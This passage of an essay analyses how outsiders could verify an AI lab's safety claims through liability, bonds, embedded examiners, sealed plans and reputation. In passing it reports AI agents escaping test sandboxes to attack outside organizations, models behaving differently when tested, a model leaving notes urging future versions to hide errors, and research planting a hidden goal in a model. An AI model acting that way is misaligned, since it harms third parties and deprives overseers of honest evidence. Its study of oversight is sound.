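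The company's directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care. The SEC also reviews the document. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft in June, several months before the public saw one. Several people who could be held liable have therefore checked the document's claims, whereas SSI didn't need anyone's approval to write its web page.

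Buyers can't recover more than the offering price, so Anthropic could forfeit up to $81.3 billion over false statements in the filing. In practice, they recover only what the falsehood cost them. If its discovery lowered the share price by a fifth of the offering price, Anthropic would owe about $16 billion. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, its expected loss would be $1.6 billion, less than the $2 billion that trust is worth in the earlier example. The right to sue also expires three years after the offering at the latest, which may be too soon to learn whether a lab was careful with its most powerful systems.

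Nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages are about what could go wrong, including models that resist being shut down, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic says that it relies on judgement calls when it releases models and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

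Anthropic's warnings that its safeguards may fail help protect it from lawsuits, because an investor who has read them can hardly claim that Anthropic hid the possibility. A careless company would want the same protection, so the warnings are weak evidence of how careful Anthropic is, even though admissions are usually more believable than boasts. The protection is incomplete, because American courts have let investors sue companies that described something as a mere possibility when it had already happened.

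On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. On thezvi's reading, the filing is more cautious and says that pacing has to happen across the industry. Investors could sue over Amodei's promise only if breaking it cost them money. If Anthropic rushed out a dangerous model and its shares rose, investors would have no loss to claim, and the people in danger would have no claim under securities law. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus about the risks to everyone besides investors.

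SSI sells its shares privately, so it has no prospectus and no duty to publish one, but it is still illegal for it to lie to investors. In 2022, an American jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the private blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors, but acquitted her of defrauding patients. Private investors who sue for fraud usually have to prove that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly, and that they relied on what it said. This would be hard to prove for a phrase as vague as "always remains ahead". Investors may also prefer to settle quietly, since a public lawsuit would reduce the value of the shares they still hold.

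SSI could create a stronger liability by contract. It could promise investors specific safety practices and let them demand their money back if it broke the promise. But investors would demand a refund only if they thought it was worth more than their shares. If SSI had cut corners and was about to succeed, they would want to keep the shares. A contract that required SSI to pay an independent charity instead, and let the charity enforce it, would not have this weakness.

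### When employees give up their shares

Sometimes an employee, rather than the lab, forfeits something. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned about the risks of increasingly powerful AI. NDTV reported that he left before he had earned the right to keep his equity. Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk at OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign away his right to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

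Such a sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere. Suppose two employees each have $10 million in shares. One thinks there is an even chance that AI will kill everyone and make the shares useless, so she values them at only $5 million. The other doesn't believe this and values them at the full $10 million. If the attention from a dramatic resignation is worth $7 million to each of them, only the believer resigns.

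A sincere person can still be mistaken, and may be warning about something other than the employer's conduct. According to Singh, Coxon argued that competition between developers could make it harder to put safety first, and called for more coordination between companies and governments. This is an informed insider's judgement about the whole industry and doesn't identify a promise that Anthropic broke, so it would not have triggered any of the bonds described above.

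If employees gave up less by leaving, each resignation would be weaker evidence of sincerity, but more people would feel able to speak, so outsiders would probably learn more, particularly about a lab with no customers to complain. SSI could publish its standard employment agreement and guarantee that anyone who leaves may keep the shares they have earned and criticize the company. A careless lab could publish the same terms, but it would risk criticism from its former employees.

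## When does letting outsiders in prove something?

A lab that posts a bond or accepts a long delay may be sincere and still be wrong, as may an employee who resigns in protest. The lab's sacrifice can show what its leaders intend and how much they trust their system, but not whether the system is safe.

An overconfident lab may even send the strongest signal. In the bond example, being trusted was worth $2 billion to a lab, so it would post any bond it expected to cost less than that. Suppose two labs each have a 10 percent chance of forfeiting their bond. One estimates this correctly and will post up to $20 billion. The other thinks the chance is 1 percent and will post up to $200 billion. Outsiders who compared the two bonds would trust the second lab more, even though it understands its risks less well.

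### Two labs that found out late

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from July 11 to 13, 2026. The attack began during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations, Anadolu Agency reported. The models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been cut off from it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The tests dated back to April.

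In both cases, the lab may have sincerely believed that its agents could not get out. If the labs had posted bonds in June, outsiders would have learned of that belief but not of the flaw in the containment.

### Agreeing to an examination

A lab that lets in an outside examiner gives the public two pieces of evidence. Its consent is a signal about the lab, and the examiner's result comes from testing the system or how the lab handles it. People easily confuse the two, for example by treating the announcement of an audit as a favorable audit report.

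Outsiders can learn something from a lab's consent to an examination only if the examiner can publish bad findings. Suppose any lab that agrees loses 1 unit of value in staff time and exposed secrets, and another 20 if a bad finding is published. A careful lab has a 10 percent chance of a bad finding, so it expects to lose 3 units. A careless lab has a 60 percent chance, so it expects to lose 13. If being trusted is worth 10 units, only the careful lab agrees.

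If the labs could block two thirds of all bad findings, the careless lab's expected loss would fall from 13 to 5. It would then agree to the examination too, and outsiders could no longer tell the labs apart by their consent. Letting the labs choose a friendly examiner, or end the examination when it starts going badly, would have the same effect.

Even if agreeing to let outsiders in proved that a lab was careful, outsiders would still not know whether its system was safe. Suppose careful labs build safe systems 70 percent of the time and careless labs 30 percent. Outsiders who think a lab equally likely to be careful or careless should give its system a 50 percent chance of being safe. Proof that the lab is careful raises this to 70 percent. To be more confident than that, they need evidence about the system itself.

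### How much a pass is worth

The value of a pass depends mostly on how often the examiner passes unsafe systems. Let *p* be the chance that a system is safe before the examination, *a* the share of safe systems that the examiner passes, and *u* the share of unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system is safe after it passes is

*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*u*].

An examiner might pass 95 percent of safe systems and 60 percent of unsafe ones. If 100 safe and 100 unsafe systems were examined, 95 safe ones and 60 unsafe ones would pass. A system that passed would then have a 61 percent (95/155) chance of being safe. The table compares this examiner with a strict one and a lenient one, again assuming that half the systems are safe. All the pass rates are invented.

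| Examiner | Safe systems passed | Unsafe systems passed | Chance of safety after a pass | Chance of safety after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Middling | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Lenient | 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |

Because the lenient examiner almost never fails a safe system, a fail is strong evidence that a system is unsafe. But only about one system in 18 fails, and a pass is almost no evidence of safety. A pass from the middling examiner would raise the chance that the careful lab's system is safe from 70 to 79 percent.

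Several examiners can do better than one if they make different mistakes. Three independent passes from middling examiners would raise the estimated chance of safety from 50 to 80 percent. But if an AI model can recognize a test and behave well until it is over, it may fool all three examiners, in which case the second and third passes add very little evidence.

Research by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research showed that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors from users.

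The timing of an examination matters too. Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. A tester who sees only the model can't judge those procedures. A lab without products might never release a model, so an examination planned for just before release might never happen.

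Nobody knows the real pass rates of any AI examiner. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts have not agreed on what counts as the state of the art in risk assessment. The methods used for nuclear reactors assume that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for an AI that can do almost anything on a computer. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining it.

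Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. A model that does well on a safety benchmark may have learned to game it. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to check. SSI's claim that safety "always remains ahead", for example, is too vague to verify.

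One way to estimate how often an examiner passes unsafe models is to give the examiner a model with a known fault. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team failed, and it could question the model but had no access to its training data or internal workings. Four teams are too few for a reliable estimate, and a fault that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises on its own. But the result suggests that examiners with less access will pass more unsafe systems.

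### Who pays the examiner?

An honest examiner may still profit from telling the public very little. Alessandro Lizzeri showed this in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), which models a certifier who learns the quality of each seller's goods and decides in advance how much to reveal to buyers.

Suppose goods are worth between 0 and 1 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and only the seller and the certifier know the value. If the certifier revealed each value exactly and charged a fee of 0.25, sellers whose goods are worth more than 0.5 would pay it. The rest would sell without a certificate for 0.25, the average value of their goods. The certifier would earn 0.25 from half the sellers, or 0.125 per seller, and no other fee would bring in more.

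The certifier earns more by revealing only that a seller has a certificate. If every seller has one, buyers pay the average value, 0.5, and suspect that anyone without one has the worst goods. Even the best sellers then have to buy a certificate, and the certifier can charge them all almost 0.5. It earns four times as much as it would by revealing everything, and buyers learn nothing about the goods. When some goods would harm buyers, the certifier reveals only whether a product meets the minimum standard.

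Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, but this depends on buyers noticing which certificates are informative. If labs choose their examiners and the public can't tell a strict one from a lenient one, examiners may compete by being lenient.

Unlike Lizzeri's certifier, many environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat lied. The state required polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

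The two-year trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for the new system and left the others under the old one. Under the new system, the regulator randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians re-measured a random sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures were accurate.

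Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. If every plant they reported really was over the limit, then out of every 100 plants they passed 52 of the 59 violators and all 41 clean ones. A plant that passed then had a 41/93, or 44 percent, chance of being clean, barely more than the 41 percent for plants in general. These auditors were about as informative as the lenient examiner in the table.

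Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. If that reduction held for particulate matter, only about 10 of every 100 plants would have violated the standard and still passed, and a pass would have raised the chance that a plant was clean to about 80 percent. The plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations in response, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

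The trial doesn't show how much the change of payer achieved by itself, because the auditors were also randomly assigned and had their measurements repeated. The repeat measurements would also be the hardest part to copy for AI. A technician can put a second probe in the same chimney, but nobody has an instrument that measures whether an AI system is safe. A second team could still repeat an examiner's tests and interviews, and giving examiners faulty models like the one Marks and colleagues trained could keep them alert.

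### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let "embedded evaluators" work inside the company, with access much like that of its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. Three months later, one company had done more than the other to keep its promise.

Outside reviewers began with limited freedom to publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed that when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published (METR, 2026). In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

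Anthropic then gave way on much of this. On October 15, it announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, NDTV reports. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

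Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The assessors get some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the firm's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares three of the arrangements.

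| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed questions, models and periods; pre-approved employees | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| Publication | No veto on risk findings; narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Own report with redactions; nothing about internal-only models |
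| Duration | Began by mid-October | Four months | Six weeks from early December |

Some safety researchers were disappointed with OpenAI's terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's pledge.

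The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most when the comparison is with SSI, because a lab without products has only internal models. Under Transluce's terms, an examiner could spend six weeks at such a lab and be unable to publish any results. OpenAI's arrangement partly remedies this by having Transluce give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone above management will read them.

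Apollo Research can publish what it hears from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. This makes it hard for OpenAI to hide that it has withheld a fact.

Both companies run these programs voluntarily, so they can presumably end them. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and the board committee if it disagrees with a restriction, but OpenAI decides whether to grant extra access. An examiner who expects to need the lab's permission again next year has a reason to be tactful, even if the lab pays them nothing.

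### Who pays in practice?

METR says it doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing costs and office space. Neither depends on a fee the way Lizzeri's certifier does, but the labs still choose their examiners, as the plants in Gujarat did.

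Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic itself writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. Accenture may meet that test because it has plenty of other clients, but it would still have a valuable partnership to lose.

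### What METR found

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic suggest that an examiner can publish criticism of a lab and still be given access again. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access later that year. One case can't rule out that examiners soften their findings, but a careless lab would have had good reason to look for a different examiner.

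On November 5, METR published two more reports from an 11-week study. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

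METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Only someone with access to both versions could have noticed that the public statement, though not false, sounded more certain than Anthropic was.

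Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's examiners disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious argument, but any lab could also use it to remove something embarrassing. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement that the redactions didn't change its main conclusions.

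McCandlish also noted that this study began well before the September promise and is separate from it. So by December, the best published evidence from inside Anthropic had come from an older arrangement. OpenAI's program had produced agreements, and Transluce's six weeks of access were just about to start.

### A pledge that six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could make outside examination routine. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic describes the relevant clause as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, while OpenAI describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

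Signing reveals little about any one company, because all six made the same promise with a president watching. OpenAI's November agreements also reveal little. The company tied them to the accord and announced them the same week that California sued it over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, and a careless lab in that position would probably have invited examiners too.

But pressure weakens only the signal a lab sends by agreeing to be examined. If the examiner is competent and free to publish, a pass is equally good evidence whether the lab was reluctant or eager. A government that wants evidence about AI systems could therefore require examinations instead of waiting for labs to volunteer. It would lose only what it could have learned from seeing which labs agreed.

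Common examinations would also help the labs. OpenAI wrote in November that it increasingly makes important safety decisions, such as its pause in training, without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. SSI has not signed the accord, although its investor Nvidia has.

### An examination for a lab with secrets

Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that a lab can admit examiners and still keep some of its most valuable secrets, since METR's team works without seeing the architecture of the models. SSI could reasonably object that its ideas are all it has, but it could still let examiners question its models on its own computers, read its accident records and interview its staff. Visitors could leave their phones in the Faraday cage, as job candidates already do.

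Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm particular claims without sharing all the evidence, and notes that nuclear powers have let rivals inspect their weapons sites. For this to work, SSI would have to make claims that an auditor could find false. It might state, for example, that no model has contacted an outside computer without permission since January, or that a fifth of its computing power goes to safety research. An auditor could check either claim and publish only whether it is true.

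A lab with about 50 employees has an advantage because a team of six examiners could interview everyone in a few weeks, so management would not need to choose who is interviewed. The lab could still mislead the examiners by showing them a well-behaved model and hiding a more dangerous one. The examiners could check for this by comparing the computing power used to build the models they saw with the total the lab had used. If those models accounted for only 60 percent of the total, the examiners would ask how the lab had used the rest.

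Neolabs could also borrow the design from Gujarat. Each would pay into a common fund, which would assign examiners at random, pay them a fixed fee and send a second team to repeat some of the work. No lab could then reward a lenient examiner with another contract. Small labs might worry more than large ones that an examiner would carry their ideas to a competitor, so the fund would need to bar examiners from working for a rival for some time afterwards. OpenAI's protocols include such cooling-off periods, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

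The lab would also have to give up control over the examiners' verdict. It could insist on removing every technical detail, as long as the examiners could publish their conclusion, describe what they were unable to see, and say if the lab ended the examination early. A lab that objected that even this would reveal too much would have to explain which secret a conclusion without technical details could expose.

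### Sealing a safety plan

A lab that isn't ready to publish its safety plan could use a cryptographic hash function to prove later that it had one. This procedure turns any document into a short string of characters. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 64 characters, whatever the document's length. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find a second text that gives the same string.

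The lab would write its plan, add a long random number at the end, and publish only the hash. The random number stops outsiders from discovering the plan by hashing likely wordings. A year later, the lab would publish the plan and the number, and anyone could check whether they produced the same hash. Robert Hooke did something similar when he published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and gave the solution two years later.

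A match proves that the text existed when the lab published the hash and hasn't changed since. For example, the plan might say that the lab will stop training if a model tries to deceive its testers more than once in 1,000 trials. If the lab published the plan's hash before the test, it couldn't quietly raise that limit to five in 1,000 after a bad result.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the plan was any good, that the lab believed in it, or that anyone followed it. A careless lab can calculate a hash in less than a second, so publishing one doesn't distinguish it from a careful lab. It could also publish hashes of ten plans and reveal only the plan that made it look best. To prevent this, the lab would have to number its hashes, announce in advance when it would reveal each text, and leave copies with someone who would publish them if it didn't.

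Sealing a plan works better if an examiner can also read it in private, confirm that it matches the published hash, and check whether the lab is following it. Outsiders would then learn whether the lab was following the plan before they could read it themselves.

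## Can reputation work for a lab that has never sold anything?

Most companies earn their customers' trust without posting a bond or sealing their plans. A restaurant owner who buys cheap fish saves money tonight but may lose the regulars. Fear of losing customers can keep a seller honest without courts or inspectors, but it depends on future sales, and SSI has not sold anything yet.

### The profit a cheat would lose

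Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the fear of losing future sales is strong enough to keep a seller honest. In their model, buyers can't judge a product's quality until they have bought it. If a seller cheats, all buyers find out and never buy from it again. The seller therefore compares what it would gain by cheating once with all the profit it would lose afterwards.

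Suppose a seller earns a profit of 1 a year and has a discount factor of 0.9, so a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. Its future profit is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If each year also has a 30 percent chance of being the seller's last, the factor falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and future profit is worth only 0.63/0.37, or about 1.7. If cheating once brings in 5 but ends all future profit, the seller stays honest in the first case and cheats in the second.

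Buyers could keep the second seller honest by paying more. If it made a profit of 3 a year, its future profits would be worth about 5.1, slightly more than it could gain by cheating. This assumes that the higher price doesn't also make cheating more profitable, although in the full model it does. Klein and Leffler compare the extra payment to "protection money". A seller whose price only covers costs it could recover elsewhere has no future profit to lose, so it will cheat even though everyone will hear about it.

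Sellers also have something to lose if they have spent money on things that are worthless without customers, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works like a bond. SSI's nearest equivalent may be its name, which would become an embarrassment if the company were caught being careless, though changing it would cost little.

SSI has no profit to lose yet, though it presumably hopes for a very large one. That hope may not make it careful. In Klein and Leffler's model, a seller that cheats gives up its future profits, but a lab in a race might cheat to get them. Suppose the first lab to build a superintelligence earns 100. A lab that takes care has a 40 percent chance of being first, and a lab that cuts corners has a 60 percent chance. Outsiders catch one in ten labs that cut corners, and those labs earn nothing. Taking care is worth 40 on average, and cutting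 corners is worth 0.9 × 60, or 54. Outsiders would have to catch more than a third of the labs that cut corners to make care the better choice.

A lab with no users also has few occasions to damage its reputation. In the model by Arghal and colleagues, a user learns about an AI agent only by giving it a task. An agent that expects to fail can therefore protect its reputation by getting the user not to give it the task.

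### The last-period problem

Klein and Leffler point out that their mechanism fails if everyone knows when a seller will close. In its last year the seller has no future sales to protect, so it cheats, and buyers who expect this won't pay for quality that year. The seller then has no future sales to protect in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. If buyers know only that the seller will close someday, a high enough price can still keep it honest for most of its life, but it will cheat those who buy in its last year.

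A straight-shot lab is closer to this second case. Outsiders don't know when its decisive release will come, but the lab will know sooner than they do.

A good record may even be part of a deception. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. An enemy can gain by acting like a friend for a while, telling the truth about small matters so that people will believe a lie about a large one. Suppose that all careful labs and six in ten careless ones keep a clean record until their final release. An outsider who first saw a 50 percent chance that a lab was careful should raise that to only about 63 percent after seeing a clean record.

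Two papers from 1982 explain why reputations can survive when everyone knows the interactions will end. Both start from a puzzle about a chain store that faces a series of possible rivals, one in each town. The store would like to scare off later rivals by starting a price war with the first, but a price war costs it more than sharing the market. It has no reason to fight the last rival, because no one is left to scare off. The last rival knows this, so fighting the second-to-last wouldn't deter it either. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first rival, so the store never fights anyone.

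*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) adds a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. In the paper's example, this chance is 10 percent, and a rival gains 0.5 if the store gives way and loses 0.5 if the store fights. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight, because giving way once would reveal that it is ordinary. Rivals foresee this and stay out until only three are left, whether the store began with ten rivals or a hundred. When the first of those three enters, an ordinary store fights with a probability of only one third, and it never fights the last rival.

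If there is only one rival, an ordinary store gives way immediately, and the rival can rely only on its first guess about the store. A lab that plans a single release is closest to this case, because it has no earlier rounds in which to build a reputation.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) describes rivals who suspect that the store may be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting entrants. The store will give up more profit to keep its reputation when it has more markets left to defend and cares more about the future, because the reputation is then worth more. The table applies these models to a careless lab that wants outsiders to believe it is careful.

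| Model | Early on | At the final release |
|---|---|---|
| Klein and Leffler | Takes care if future profit is worth more than cutting corners | Cuts corners |
| Sobel | Is reliable in small matters | Cashes in its reputation if enough is at stake |
| Kreps and Wilson | Imitates a careful lab | Stops imitating, perhaps a few rounds before the end |
| Milgrom and Roberts | Pays to protect its reputation | Has no reason to keep paying |
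| Arghal and colleagues | Weighs exaggeration against later trust | Claims to be confident whatever it knows, if outsiders might act on it |

A lab that really is careful behaves well in the last round too, just as a store that enjoys fighting rivals will fight even the last one. In all the models, however, a clean record is least informative about the decision that matters most.

Reputation could still matter after a lab's first release. Sutskever told Patel that even a straight-shot lab would release its superintelligence gradually, and between stages it would have customers to lose. This would help only if the dangerous decisions came after the first sale, rather than during training, and if the system didn't make its owner so powerful that customers' goodwill no longer mattered.

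### How far can outsiders rely on Sutskever's record?

SSI has almost no record, but its founder, Sutskever, has a scientific reputation that took decades to build. Klein and Leffler note that an entrepreneur's skills may lose much of their value if customers desert the firm, so those skills also give buyers some assurance. Sutskever would probably lose much of his reputation if SSI turned out to be reckless.

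Sutskever's record also includes some decisions that involved personal risk or sacrifice. In July 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he chose to co-lead its team on controlling very capable AI. That November he voted with other board members to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, at great risk to his own position. He later testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Someone who cared only about money or status would have had little reason to do this. He also turned down Meta's offer to buy SSI.

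But within days of the vote, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in it and signed a letter demanding Altman's return. When he left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AI under Altman and its other leaders. Three days later, Jan Leike publicly accused OpenAI of neglecting safety. Sutskever may have changed his mind about Altman, or he may have wanted to leave politely. Either way, outsiders who relied on his public statements would have missed a serious concern he had put in writing for the directors.

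Much of his fame also comes from scientific work, which is evidence of ability. Arghal and colleagues treat an agent's honesty and its ability as separate unknowns, and outsiders should do the same with a founder. A brilliant researcher is more likely to build a superintelligence, so it is more important to know whether he is careful, but outsiders can't infer that from his brilliance.

Sutskever's record still makes it less likely that SSI's talk of safety is only marketing, because he worried about the subject before he had a company to promote. It is weaker evidence of what he would do with a nearly finished system, a rival close behind and investors waiting, because he never had the final say at OpenAI. He may not have it at SSI either, since outsiders don't know what rights its investors hold. The people behind a promise can also change quickly, as Daniel Gross's departure shows.

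### Recruits as repeat customers

SSI deals repeatedly with the researchers it wants to hire and keep. They can turn down an offer or quit at any time, so a bad reputation could hurt the company long before it sells anything.

Suppose 50 employees each accept $1 million a year less than a rival would pay because they believe SSI is careful. SSI then saves $50 million a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping their trust is worth $450 million. If each year has a 30 percent chance of being the last in which SSI needs them, that value falls to about $85 million. Both figures are small compared with the billions that a lab might expect from finishing first. SSI would lose more if researchers it couldn't replace quit, but a lab close to finishing may need them less, particularly if AI can do more of their work.

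This pressure also works only if recruits care about safety and can learn from current or former employees how SSI treats it.

### Three promises by AI developers

Companies with products have more to lose than SSI, so their promises are a useful test of how well reputation works. In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team led by Sutskever and Leike 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to its share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike had already said publicly that his team was struggling for computing power.

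The promise was less exact than it sounded and left OpenAI a lot of discretion. It covered only computing power secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later quadrupled, the promised amount would equal only 5 percent of it. OpenAI didn't publish any accounts or say how much the team would get each year. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could claim that it still has time. Outsiders learned of the problem from former employees, not from any disclosure the promise required.

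The second, broader promise came in 2023 and 2024, when 16 companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments sought by the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave. They gave each company a point for every indicator it had met, according to its own publications up to the end of 2024.

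| | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, the highest | 83% |
| Average of the 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights. But a zero means only that the search found too little public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses against theft. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. Some commitments also made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. Under this method, a company as quiet as SSI would score close to zero no matter how careful it was.

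More than a year after most of the companies signed, outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its promises, so a low score doesn't prove that it broke them. Even a high score doesn't show that a company did anything it wouldn't have done anyway. OpenAI got the top score despite being accused of giving its own safety team too little computing power, so a good record on one set of promises didn't guarantee a good record on others.

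Anthropic made the third promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone. The company also said that tests for dangerous abilities were less conclusive than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might not be able to achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

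Critics replied that Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and that a commitment to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the lab. A careless lab could also use Anthropic's main argument, since any lab can say the world is safer with it in the lead.

The change is weak evidence that Anthropic is careless, because a careful company might have done the same. In the game between two labs described earlier, a lab that expects its rival to cut corners does better by cutting corners too, even though it would have preferred mutual caution. The change is much stronger evidence that a lab's promise to pause even if its rivals don't may not last, especially if the lab can rewrite the promise itself. Anthropic did at least announce the change, whereas some edits to safety policies have gone unannounced.

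### Did anyone punish them?

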